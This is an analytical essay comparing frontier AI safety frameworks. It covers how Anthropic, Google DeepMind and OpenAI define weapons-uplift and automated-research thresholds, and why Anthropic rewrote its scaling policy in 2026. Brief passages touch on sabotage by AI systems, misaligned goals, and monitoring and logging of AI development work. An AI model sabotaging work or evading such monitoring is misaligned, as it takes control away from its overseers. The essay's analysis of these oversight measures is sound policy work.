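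The precise definition did not fully match the general one. It covered only biology, although the threshold was meant to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons too. It also left unclear whether the attacker had to be a state, since a private group could recruit recent biology graduates as well.

Version 3.0 no longer mentioned states in this threshold. It covered "threat actors", such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing, and a model only had to give them significant help. But the weapon had to have the potential for damage "far beyond" that of past catastrophes such as COVID-19. A model that helped a team of experts create a pandemic as damaging as COVID-19, which killed millions of people, would not have met the threshold.

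Anthropic corrected this three months later in version 3.3. The threshold now covers weapons whose consequences could be comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19. Anthropic also describes the attacker in more detail, as a team with, for example, millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading international programmes.

At the same time, Anthropic raised the standard for the model, which must now be able to "functionally substitute" for the scarce human expertise that is currently the main barrier to developing novel weapons. With the model, the team must be able to manage everything from designing the agent to deploying it, without recruiting the world-leading specialist, one of perhaps a few hundred, it would otherwise have needed. The baseline for comparison is a world with only the best AI models of 2023.

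The next table shows whether a model that provided only the help described would reach one of Anthropic's weapons thresholds, on a literal reading of each version.

| What the model makes possible | 2.1 and 2.2 | 3.0 to 3.2 | 3.3 and 3.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A science graduate makes a known biological weapon that could cause a catastrophe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A science graduate makes a chemical weapon that could harm a few people | Yes | No | No |
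| A state programme makes a known weapon much faster | Yes | No | No |
| An expert team makes a novel agent as harmful as COVID-19 without a top specialist | Probably | No | Yes |
| An expert team gets significant help with an agent far worse than COVID-19 but still needs a top specialist | Probably | Yes | No |
| A state programme makes much faster progress on a nuclear weapon | Yes | No | No |

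The chemical half of the threshold for novel weapons has little practical effect in either of the later versions. Chemical weapons don't spread from person to person, so it is hard to see how one could match the consequences of a pandemic. Anthropic's threshold for known weapons is more useful for chemical threats because it requires only the potential for catastrophe, but it applies only if the model can help people with basic technical backgrounds.

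In the log and its web entry, Anthropic doesn't explain what was wrong with the old threat model. The new wording suggests the reason may be that a shortage of top specialists stops most groups from making novel weapons, so a model would create much new danger by replacing a specialist but little by speeding up the rest of the work. In a footnote, Anthropic says it is focusing on the sorts of teams that would be realistic for real-world attackers, which may explain why it specified the team's money and training.

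This theory is plausible, but Anthropic cites no evidence for it in the policy. The threshold would come too late if money, materials or practical laboratory skill are equally important barriers, because a model that only helps with those could still make an attack much more likely. It would also come too late if a team could succeed through trial and error with a model that falls somewhat short of a world-leading specialist.

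The revision does make the threshold clearer. "Significantly help" could describe anything from a good textbook to a brilliant colleague, but evaluators can at least try to compare a model's contribution with a specialist's. They still can't safely test the whole process, so they would have to rely on expert judgement and indirect tests.

Overall, the edit probably made the threshold harder to reach in the near term, because a model is likely to offer significant help before it can replace one of the world's leading experts. The lower bar for harm makes the threshold easier to reach, but only for a model that already meets the higher standard of capability.

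A model that reached the threshold would also commit Anthropic to less than it once would have. In version 2.2, the company expected that a model able to help state programmes would need ASL-4 safeguards, which it had yet to define. Since version 3.0, it has instead planned to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses of its models, identify the most worrying routes to an attack and share what it learns with policymakers. It now lists security around Level 4 on the RAND scale as a likely requirement for the whole industry, but does not commit to meeting it alone.

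### Google DeepMind's attacker has a budget

Google DeepMind described the attacker by skill in its first framework. According to the news site DailyAI, the biosecurity threshold covered models that could significantly help an expert or non-expert develop known or novel biological threats. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind described the attacker by resources instead, and the threshold covered models that could help a low-resourced attacker cause mass casualties. Since version 3.0, the attacker has had low to medium resources, and the threshold has been additional expected harm at severe scale.

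Google DeepMind defines its CBRN threshold by the attacker's resources rather than their skill. It would cover a talented biologist working alone with little funding, and also a rich amateur if "medium" resources included that much money. Google DeepMind has no CBRN threshold for attackers with high resources, such as a well-funded state programme, and doesn't explain why. Anthropic's version 2.1 covered some state programmes, and OpenAI's Critical threshold applies to any expert, regardless of wealth.

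The definition also depends on "reference scenarios" that the framework doesn't describe. In its report on Gemini 3 Pro, Google said it used public literature, case studies, expert surveys and internal judgement to identify plausible scenarios. It called its harm estimates highly uncertain because historical and empirical data are so scarce, but considered them useful for deciding which scenarios mattered most. The Frontier Model Forum identified the same weakness in thresholds based on the estimated likelihood and severity of harm. Such thresholds measure risk directly, but developers struggle to apply them reliably.

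The flexibility has some value because Google DeepMind can consider both a beginner with a known agent and an expert with few resources and a novel agent under the same rule, along with cases in between. But outsiders can't check whether the company has considered both, because the scenarios aren't public.

The lower CBRN threshold that Google DeepMind added in version 3.1 assumes the same attackers as the higher one. The GovAI review of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* found the two levels very similar apart from the severity of the harm. The framework gives no number of deaths for either, so the boundary between them is unclear. Still, Google DeepMind extended its coverage to smaller attacks two months after Anthropic restricted its threshold for attacks by beginners to potential catastrophes.

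Google DeepMind also uses the attacker's limited resources to decide how well to protect its models from theft. It reasons that the people a model would help most with CBRN weapons are probably less able to steal it than the more sophisticated attackers in RAND's classification. That may be true, but a more skilled thief could sell them the model or publish it.

### What happened to nuclear and radiological weapons

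OpenAI and Anthropic removed their nuclear and radiological thresholds, while Google DeepMind, which began with biology, added such thresholds. As of version 3.1 of its framework, Google DeepMind is the only one of the three with a capability threshold for nuclear or radiological weapons.

OpenAI gave the fullest explanation when it made nuclear capabilities a Research Category in 2025. It argued that basic information about nuclear weapon design is public, but the expertise and information needed to build a working weapon are extensive and classified. An attacker would also need fissile material and specialised equipment. OpenAI said that, for the same reasons, nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

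The physical barriers suggest that an AI model would add little to the danger. The secrecy may prevent OpenAI from measuring how much a model adds, which is the better reason for a Research Category. If a model did become dangerous in this area, the company would strengthen its safeguards in consultation with the US government.

The barriers OpenAI described all concern nuclear weapons. It called radiological weapons a related but distinct risk, and gave them lower priority because it expected nuclear weapons to do much more harm. It did not explain why radiological weapons in particular did not meet its criteria for a threshold. OpenAI still trains its models to refuse dangerous requests about building weapons, which provides some protection against both risks.

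Anthropic dropped nuclear and radiological weapons from its thresholds in version 3.0 without giving a reason in the log. Its threshold for automated research may still partly cover them, because the company lists weapons development among the fields where very fast progress could threaten international security. A model that could do most of the work of a nuclear weapons programme might meet that threshold. But Anthropic currently evaluates the threshold only in AI research, so its tests might not detect such a model.

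*On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework*, an early critical commentary on version 1.0, suggests why a company might put biology first. It judged biological risks much scarier than chemical, radiological and nuclear ones because of how they scale and how easily AI might enable them, but concluded that developers should check for the others too, at a lower priority. Google DeepMind's current framework covers all four risks with one threshold and doesn't specify how much testing each receives.

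## Why has Anthropic kept redefining its threshold for automated AI research?

Anthropic has revised its threshold for automated AI research four times since adding it in October 2024. The threshold marks the point at which AI speeds up its own development so much that safety work may not keep pace. It is hard to define because Anthropic has to separate AI's contribution to progress from everything else that improves models, such as more chips and staff. Some of the revisions fixed ambiguities, but the latest also made the threshold harder to reach. Anthropic still concluded in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold.

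| Version | What meets the threshold | Baseline for the speed of progress | Reason in the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0, October 2024 | Automating a junior researcher's work, or dramatic acceleration | Average for 2018–2024 | Fast progress could outpace safety work |
| 2.1, March 2025 | The same two tests, as separate thresholds | Average for 2018–2024 | To clarify what needs more than ASL-3 |
| 3.0, February 2026 | A model that could fit two years of progress into one | Progress in 2018–2024 | None, only a link to a blog post |
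| 3.1, April 2026 | Replacing all research staff, or doubling the rate of progress | Expected rate without AI's help | To better reflect the original intent |
| 3.4, July 2026 | The same, with further acceleration likely | Expected rate without AI's help, and the fastest past rate without it | A constant rate of progress shouldn't count |

### The first definition

In version 2.0, Anthropic set a single threshold that a model could reach either by fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company or by dramatically accelerating "effective scaling". Anthropic measured scaling in effective compute, which combines the computation used to train a model with improvements in technique. If a new technique lets a model match the performance of one trained the old way with ten times as much computation, effective compute has risen tenfold.

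Anthropic estimated that effective compute had grown about 35-fold a year between early 2018 and early 2024 by multiplying annual growth factors of 4.2 for training computation, 2.8 for better algorithms and 3 for improvements made after the main training run. It defined dramatic acceleration as two average years of growth in one year, or 35 × 35, which it rounded to 1,000-fold. This threshold was imprecise because the third factor was only an informal estimate. Had that factor been 2, the threshold would have been about 550-fold.

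The test also counted any sufficiently large rise in the effective compute of the world's most capable model, whatever its cause, so rapid data centre construction could in principle have met it without AI doing any research.

In the log, Anthropic wrote that it added the threshold because rapid, unpredictable advances could outpace its ability to evaluate and address new risks, and because a model that could automate AI research might soon be able to automate research in other fields. Neither reason explains why it chose a doubling over some other multiple.

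### One threshold becomes two

In version 2.1, Anthropic split the two tests into separate thresholds. It called the automation of a junior researcher's work AI R&D-4 and dramatic acceleration AI R&D-5. AI R&D-4 required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case", a written argument that the company had identified and reduced the risks from models pursuing misaligned goals. AI R&D-5 required at least ASL-4 security, which is meant to stop states from stealing a model.

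Anthropic said the split was meant to clarify which thresholds needed more than ASL-3. Separating the two tests was sensible, since automating one junior job is far less alarming than doubling the speed of the whole field. But the split also relaxed the precautions for the easier test, AI R&D-4. In version 2.0, Anthropic expected to need more than ASL-3 security for either test, though especially for dramatic acceleration. Under version 2.1, ASL-3 was enough for AI R&D-4. Anthropic did not mention this relaxation in its log, which lists only "additional detail" on safeguards.

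Anthropic also stopped specifying how it would measure the automation of junior work. Version 2.0 referred to performance on representative tasks, but the full definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) does not.

By February 2026, Anthropic had acknowledged that it was becoming harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed the lower threshold, AI R&D-4. It determined that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that this required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every new model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so that its precautions would not depend entirely on that judgement.

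Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy with version 3.0 and dropped the lower threshold. The new threshold covered AI that could fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams. As a working test, Anthropic asked whether a model could compress two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Version 3.0 omitted the 35-fold and 1,000-fold estimates, so the policy no longer defined how to measure a year of progress.

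Version 3.0 kept part of AI R&D-4 in a separate threshold for sabotage by AI systems that people rely on heavily, and Anthropic promised to describe the state of that risk in its Risk Reports. But the company no longer had a threshold for models that could do a junior researcher's job.

### What counts as doubling

Readers of version 3.0 found its test, compressing two years of progress into one, ambiguous. According to Anthropic, this could have meant doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or the productivity of researchers. In version 3.1, the company specified that it meant the rate of improvement in capabilities.

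Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.1* (2026) gives an example in which computation grows threefold in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, so effective compute grows ninefold. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one. Because the gains multiply, effective compute would then grow 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year, rather than the 18-fold that comes from doubling the ninefold figure.

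Now suppose that AI tools double researchers' productivity, and that this doubles the pace of algorithmic improvement. Algorithms would become nine times as efficient in a year, instead of three times. But better research tools wouldn't immediately lead to more data centres, so computation might still grow only threefold. Total growth would be 27-fold, equivalent to a year and a half of normal progress. Researchers would have to make three years of algorithmic progress in one to reach 81-fold growth while computation grew at its usual pace.

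Even 27-fold is optimistic because, as Anthropic notes, doubling the inputs to research does not necessarily double the rate of progress. A researcher who writes code twice as fast may still have to wait just as long for each experiment to run, and the easiest discoveries may already have been made. A company could therefore truthfully report that its staff were twice as productive and still be well below the threshold.

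Basing the threshold on the rate of progress makes sense given the danger Anthropic has in mind, because safety depends on how quickly models become more capable. But productivity gains probably appear before progress speeds up, so a threshold based on progress gives a later warning than one based on productivity.

### The disputed size of the April revision

Anthropic presented version 3.1 as a minor update on its web page but acknowledged substantive changes to this threshold in the log. The log is more accurate. Besides settling the meaning of "double", Anthropic made three changes to the threshold that it didn't mention on the web page:

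- It added a second way to meet the threshold. Models that could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than five times the cost, would count whatever the speed of progress.
- It replaced the historical baseline. Instead of progress in 2018–2024, Anthropic would compare the current rate with the rate it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research.
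- It added a test of cause. The automation of research or engineering had to be a plausible explanation for a substantial part of the doubling, and continuing the trend had to be capable of causing even greater acceleration.

The staff replacement test makes the threshold easier to reach by adding another way to cross it, while the test of cause makes it harder to reach by not counting a doubling that comes only from hiring or buying more chips. The new baseline could make it easier or harder, depending on whether ordinary progress has slowed down or sped up since 2024.

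Comparing the present with a world without AI tools is a good way to isolate their effect, but nobody can observe that world, so Anthropic has to estimate how fast its researchers would have worked in it. Under the old baseline, people could at least debate what had happened between 2018 and 2024.

### When progress stays constant

The new baseline left it unclear whether a company would cross the threshold if AI only offset a slowdown, a question Anthropic addressed three months later. Suppose ordinary progress halves, perhaps because good ideas become harder to find, but AI tools double the remaining rate. Progress continues at its old speed, yet it is twice as fast as it would be without AI.

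Anthropic says in the change log of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that it has not redefined the threshold. The threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, in which better AI produces still better AI ever more quickly. If AI's growing help only makes up for a slowdown elsewhere, there may be good reason to expect the trend to stay flat. The company also acknowledges that the threshold has "proven difficult to operationalize".

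Anthropic added a second baseline. Progress must now be at least twice the rate expected without AI and at least twice the fastest rate the company has seen without significant help from AI, sustained over at least three generations of models. Anthropic also now requires that greater acceleration "seems likely", rather than that the trend "could lead" to it.

The table illustrates the effect under the assumption that the old rate of progress, set at 100, was also the fastest sustained rate without AI. The last row shows a possible next stage, in which the ordinary slowdown stops but AI tools keep improving.

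| Stage | Rate without AI tools | Speed-up from AI tools | Actual rate | Double the rate without AI? | Also double the old rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI tools | 100 | None | 100 | No | No |
| Constant progress | 50 | 2 times | 100 | Yes | No |
| Slowdown stops | 50 | 4 times | 200 | Yes | Yes |

Anthropic's answer is reasonable if the aim is to detect when progress is too fast to leave safety researchers enough time. If the rate of progress stays constant, they have as long to prepare for each new generation of models as before. The historical baseline is also easier to check than an imagined world without AI. The problem arose only because Anthropic had removed such a baseline in April. On the reading that Anthropic later confirmed, progress that stayed at its 2018–2024 rate could not have met the test in version 3.0.

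But the argument depends on a flat trend, which Anthropic expects only if the slowdown continues to offset the acceleration. There is no obvious reason why it should. Growth in computation might slow for a few years and then level off, while AI tools keep getting better. An earlier warning would also have been more useful, because in the last row of the table, AI is already making research four times as fast by the time progress reaches twice its old rate.

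The threshold also matters for reasons other than speed. Once it is met, Anthropic plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by employees or AI systems. Such monitoring is valuable whenever a company relies heavily on AI to build AI, and in the constant case half of all progress depends on AI tools. Anthropic has a separate threshold for misaligned AI, which it could argue covers this reliance. That threshold requires an account of the company's monitoring, but it doesn't come with the same plan to log all critical development work.

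A lower threshold with lighter precautions would answer much of this objection. Anthropic writes in the policy that it may be sensible to add one that is earlier or easier to measure. AI R&D-4 was earlier, though the company's trouble with Opus 4.6 shows it wasn't easy to measure.

The July edit can only make the doubling test harder to meet, because Anthropic added one condition and strengthened another. Its stated reason may still be sincere. Anthropic described the disputed case in the log and explained its answer, which is much more than it did for most changes to its thresholds. But it presented the edit as settling a question of interpretation and didn't say that the threshold would now be harder to reach.

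### Meeting the threshold by forecast

Over the following months, Anthropic's published assessments came closer to reporting a doubling in the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in its August Risk Report the company found signs that progress had sped up by less than a factor of two. The company was fairly confident that factors other than AI had caused the speed-up of 2025, though it thought AI had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trend. If the faster pace of 2025 counts as progress without significant help from AI, it becomes part of the new baseline, and progress must reach twice that rate, rather than twice the slower earlier rate, to meet the threshold.

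*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by thezvi, reports that the September system card for Claude Opus 5.5 estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. By the start of November, Anthropic had still not designated any model as exceeding the threshold.

METR, which had access to an unredacted version of the August report, partly disagreed. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner recounts that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 times from the private report's figures. Most of the relevant researchers at both organisations still leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by then.

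The measurements are too imprecise to distinguish a figure of 1.97 from 2. In a broader assessment that thezvi quotes, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. The uncertainty range was roughly 1.3 to 3, so progress could be well below the threshold or well above it. METR thought AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, concluded from the report that Anthropic appeared to have crossed the threshold already.

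Anthropic reached the same conclusion within days, but for different reasons. It was preparing to sell shares to the public, and in an amended filing on 10 November it said that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress". The day before, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, though it called the assessment uncertain.

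The two statements are compatible, as Zinner points out, because the policy lets Anthropic count a doubling it expects as well as one it observes. This is useful because benchmark results show acceleration only after the research that caused it, so if Anthropic had to wait for them, its precautions could come too late. Anthropic admitted in an earlier version of the filing that it had previously failed to identify a significant acceleration until afterwards.

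But forecasts are much harder for outsiders to check. Anthropic redacted some of its forecasts for future models from METR's published work, and the filing doesn't identify the future models or give a timeframe for the expected acceleration. In a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other developers go faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check and promised a report on where Anthropic stood against its policy.

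The determination also exposes a mismatch in the policy between the acceleration test, which concerns the overall pace of progress, and some of its consequences, which apply to individual models. For example, Anthropic must obtain an external review of a heavily redacted Risk Report if the report covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses this threshold. If Anthropic has crossed the threshold because of models it expects to build, it is unclear whether any existing model counts as highly capable. METR did review the relevant section of the August report, but the policy does not make clear whether the next review would be required.

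Zinner still cited version 3.4 of the policy on 12 November. Another revision may follow, since UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* reports that the company was considering an update to preserve human control over the development of frontier models.

At the end of November, Anthropic also adopted a precaution that doesn't require it to measure acceleration. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve future ones. Chief executive Dario Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days in the same announcement, so the company's rule is fairly weak by his standard. But anyone with access to the dates can check whether Anthropic has followed it, whereas they couldn't use dates to check for a doubling relative to a world without AI.

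### OpenAI's version

OpenAI's 2025 framework also sets thresholds for AI research, in a category called AI Self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if its effect, relative to a 2024 baseline, is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It reaches Critical if it amounts to a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. OpenAI's example is an improvement like the one from o1 to o3 in about four weeks.

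OpenAI's High threshold is close to the measure that Anthropic rejected, because it concerns how much help researchers receive rather than how much faster progress becomes. It works better than Anthropic's threshold when AI tools offset a slowdown and the pace of progress stays constant. A company in that position would be far from a fivefold acceleration, but it might well reach High and have to strengthen its safeguards.

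OpenAI's Critical threshold is much more demanding than Anthropic's doubling, but its fixed 2024 baseline gives evaluators a pace to compare against. Evaluators could still disagree about what counts as a generation. The model must also cause the acceleration, so OpenAI, like Anthropic, would have to separate AI's effect from that of extra computing power.

OpenAI changed these thresholds substantially in April 2025. In the 2023 beta, they were part of Model Autonomy, and a model could reach Critical by conducting AI research entirely on its own, for example by finding and confirming a way to double computing efficiency. One such discovery is a far lower bar than a sustained fivefold acceleration, although the model had to make it without human help. As of September 2026, OpenAI had not changed the thresholds again.

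## Why did Anthropic rewrite its whole policy in 2026?

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy because it no longer wanted to promise to keep the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of what its competitors did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, separates what the company plans to do alone from what it thinks every frontier developer should do. Anthropic's main argument for the change concerns a danger that it said had not yet appeared. Its other reasons, ambiguous tests and safeguards that one company can't provide alone, are based partly on experience.

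### What the old policy promised

Anthropic used to describe its policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards would "keep risks below acceptable levels". If a model reached a threshold before the matching safeguards were ready, the company would have to pause. In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a review for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund note that the new version drops this language. They find it unclear whether Anthropic would pause even if it failed to carry out the plans it now sets itself.

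The old promise always had an exception. Version 1.0 let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for instance if a clearly bad actor was scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was likely and imminent. Version 2.0 greatly widened the exception. If another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections, Anthropic might lower its own safeguards, and would then press the US government to regulate.

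Before version 3.0 of its policy, Anthropic started from strong future safeguards and allowed itself to weaken them if competitors lagged behind. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The rewrite weakened promises about models that Anthropic had yet to build but, as Williams and Freund stress, did not lower any protection already in place. Anthropic had deliberately left ASL-4 and later levels largely undefined, so the duty it gave up was to pause until it met standards it had never fully written. That duty still mattered, because continuing without adequate safeguards would have visibly broken the company's own rules.

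### One plan for Anthropic, another for the industry

The new policy sets two responses beside each capability threshold. The table summarises them.

| Threshold | What Anthropic plans regardless of others | What it recommends for every frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 | A strong argument that individuals and small teams won't become much more likely to cause a catastrophe |
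| Novel chemical or biological weapons | Extend those protections to more uses and advise policymakers | The same argument for well-resourced attackers |
| Sabotage by AI systems | Describe capabilities, monitoring and risk in its Risk Reports | A strong argument that AI systems won't carry out such sabotage |
| Automated research | Ambitious security projects, central logs, alignment assessments and tougher internal testing | A strong argument covering users backed by leading states, malicious insiders and the AI systems themselves |

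The difference between what Anthropic promises and what it recommends is clearest for sabotage, where it promises to report the risk but recommends that developers show the risk is low. It expects to meet the industry standard for sabotage and for known weapons, but doesn't guarantee that it will. For automated research, it says only that it broadly expects to lead the industry in reducing risks. The industry standard for automated research is very demanding and would probably require controls that even a company's chief executive couldn't get around.

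Anthropic asks for a "strong argument" because it found fixed lists of controls too rigid for future models. It admits that developers may have very different ideas of what makes a good argument. It thinks the best solution is for third parties to decide which developers must make such arguments and whether the arguments are good enough.

Two new kinds of document are meant to make up for the weaker promises. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals, such as automated attacks on its own safeguards that find more weaknesses than the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty programme. The goals are not hard commitments, but the company says it will grade its progress openly and try to avoid lowering a goal just because it can't reach it. Anthropic must also publish Risk Reports explaining whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. These reports cover every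 public model and any internal one that the company thinks poses significant extra risk.

### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic kept a conditional version of the pause in an appendix. It will delay development and deployment if it has or will soon have a model that meets its threshold for automated research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The delay will last until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, though it may stop delaying once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

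Anthropic will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor at that level can make such an argument, and will wait until its own protections are at least as good as theirs. Outside these two situations, it promises a significant effort to match any competitor's clearly better safeguard that costs about the same or less, but it won't necessarily delay to do so.

Neither promise to delay covers the case that worries Anthropic most, a close race with at least one careless competitor. Anthropic would then have neither a clear lead nor uniformly careful rivals. In November 2026, Anthropic said it had met the research threshold, but under the wording of version 3.0, even that finding wouldn't require a delay without clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

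Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and led the rewrite, published a long personal account of it. He thinks the competitor promises have little upside or downside as written. In his view, they signal the company's intentions but don't robustly solve the coordination problem, because Anthropic can't easily know how capable or well protected its rivals' internal models are. He didn't want to promise a pause whenever the company lacked proof that others were being careful, since that could force a costly pause that nobody thought was a good idea.

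### Would a pause help the least careful developer?

Anthropic presents its main reason as a collective action problem, in which each party's sensible choice depends on what the others do. It argues that the total risk from AI depends on every developer, so a careful company that paused would not stop the others. Developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The world could end up less safe than if nobody had paused.

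The policy says this situation "has not yet arisen" but is likely enough to prepare for, so this reason rests on argument and prediction. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, made it sound more immediate when he told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* quotes the interview and also reports that chief executive Dario Amodei and the board approved the new policy unanimously.

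Some steps in the argument depend on how long the pause lasts. A company that stopped for a month would still have its researchers, its existing models and most of its influence, but it might lose all three if it stopped for years. Anthropic doesn't say how long a pause would have to last before it did more harm than good, although it could have promised shorter ones.

The argument also omits the possible value of a pause as a signal. Williams and Freund think a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and might have prompted the collective action the company says it wants. Karnofsky thinks that in the present political climate Anthropic would instead look "deluded and over-alarmist", while its rivals found it easier to raise money and recruit. He doesn't rule out a unilateral pause in future, but he can't yet describe the right circumstances precisely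 enough to commit to one.

OpenAI has since provided a partial test. It wrote in November 2026 that it was pausing internal training or holding back models, including GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time to meet its safety standards. According to RBC-Ukraine's *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати*, the company said it had halted training and testing of its most powerful models in September despite losing ground to competitors.

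A leading developer can therefore slow down alone, at least for a while. But OpenAI's account supports Anthropic's claim that slowing down puts a developer at a competitive disadvantage. The account doesn't show whether less careful developers gained from the pause, as Anthropic's argument implies they would.

OpenAI now describes the problem in much the same way. RBC-Ukraine reports that the company called for shared thresholds at which every developer would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards, so that careful companies would not be at a commercial disadvantage. In September it had argued that global standards could help solve collective action problems, according to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*. That the two companies agree is some evidence that the problem is real, but both would also benefit from a rule that slowed their competitors.

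### Ambiguous tests

Anthropic's complaint about its capability thresholds is better supported by experience. In 2023, the company had hoped that crossing a threshold would be a clear event it could use to persuade other companies and governments to act.

In its announcement of version 3.0, Anthropic said that models had clearly approached some thresholds, but that it could not tell whether they had passed them. It applied the stronger safeguards as a precaution, but because it was uncertain, it had a weak case for asking others to do the same.

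Anthropic uses biology as its example. Its models now pass most of the quick, easy tests it can run, so it can no longer make a strong case that the risk is low, but passing those tests doesn't show that the risk is high either. The company supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, partly because developers had released stronger models by the time the study finished. Anthropic's description fits the trial by Hong and colleagues, although the company didn't name the study or give any figures.

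This experience is a good reason to doubt that a threshold will ever persuade a sceptical government, but a weaker reason to give up a commitment to pause. A company that can't tell whether a model is dangerous could respond with more caution, as Anthropic did when it activated ASL-3.

### Slow governments and distant safeguards

Anthropic had also expected governments to act as the dangers became clearer. It now says that policymakers have turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and that safety has gained little traction at the US federal level. The announcement cites no specific decision as evidence. It lists laws in California, New York and the European Union that require frameworks like Anthropic's, and counts them among the policy's successes. Those laws show that governments will act on transparency, but Anthropic needed governments to require expensive safeguards from everyone.

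The company's last reason is that one developer may be unable to provide the highest levels of protection. It had managed ASL-3 at a reasonable cost, but that didn't guarantee it could do the same for later levels. As evidence, Anthropic quotes RAND, which wrote in a report that Security Level 5, a standard for stopping the most capable state hackers, is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community.

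The quotation is outside evidence, but it concerns RAND's Security Level 5, a higher standard than the one Anthropic would have faced next. Williams and Freund equate the old ASL-4 security standard with RAND's Security Level 4, and a report that Level 5 is out of reach doesn't establish that Level 4 is too. For Level 4, Anthropic relies on a prediction about cost, based on its own judgement.

Anthropic says it could have avoided the difficulty by defining ASL-4 and ASL-5 loosely enough to make compliance easy. It decided that this would violate the spirit of the policy, so it chose to change the policy openly before its models reached those levels.

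### Karnofsky's account

Karnofsky instead describes the rewrite mainly as a correction of design flaws. In his account, it was not a response to high risk from current models, which he doesn't think exists, or to a sudden realisation that strong regulation was unlikely, which he thinks was already clear. He had begun pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, a year before it took effect.

For threat models, the most important flaw in the old rules was the pressure they put on risk assessment. If Anthropic had declared that a model crossed one of the upper thresholds, its policy would have required a pause that could have severely damaged the company. Karnofsky, an Anthropic employee, felt enormous pressure to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities or that safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable judgements, but his admission that the consequences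 of a finding were weighing on the finding itself is useful evidence that the official announcement doesn't contain.

He also argues that a target works best when it is ambitious but achievable. He considers resistance to jailbreaks such a target, and doubts that Anthropic would have reached its current level of resistance without the policy. He did not think protecting models from state-backed thieves was achievable in time. The company's leadership thought models might well cross the upper thresholds within about two years, and he saw no plausible way to protect them by then except by pausing or by restricting the company's business so severely that the effect would be similar.

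Anthropic could have kept the old policy and used its exception when needed. Karnofsky feared this would teach other developers to scrap a commitment as soon as it became inconvenient. He preferred that Anthropic change the policy early and explain why.

If the prospect of a pause can distort a company's assessment of its own models, as Karnofsky's account suggests, an outside assessor could remove that pressure while leaving the pause in place. Version 3.0 takes a step towards this, but requires external review only at a very high level of capability. Karnofsky defends this threshold by arguing that suitable reviewers are scarce and the practice is experimental, though he would ideally have set it somewhat lower.

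### GovAI's assessment and the critics

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first but later came to view it more favorably. They reason that Anthropic had three choices if it couldn't provide adequate safeguards. It could keep its commitment and fall behind, keep it and use the exception, or drop it and explain why. Using the exception would have given the company an incentive to claim that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They think dropping the commitment openly was the best choice. They also value the Risk Reports, particularly for covering models that Anthropic uses only internally.

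They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to deploy a model with unacceptable risks. They think a report admitting that risk is too high would attract far less scrutiny than a broken promise to pause. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker commitments without the new reports, and that Anthropic largely grades its own work. Some of their suggestions would have placed little burden on the company, such as a minimum budget or staff for its safety goals, or required board approval for any model above a certain capability level. The case for the rewrite doesn't explain why Anthropic made so few promises of this kind.

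In reply to the collective action argument, they ask for something more demanding than a return to the old policy. If only regulation can solve the problem, they argue, Anthropic should campaign harder for it, and they judge that the company's efforts fall short of what its own argument requires.

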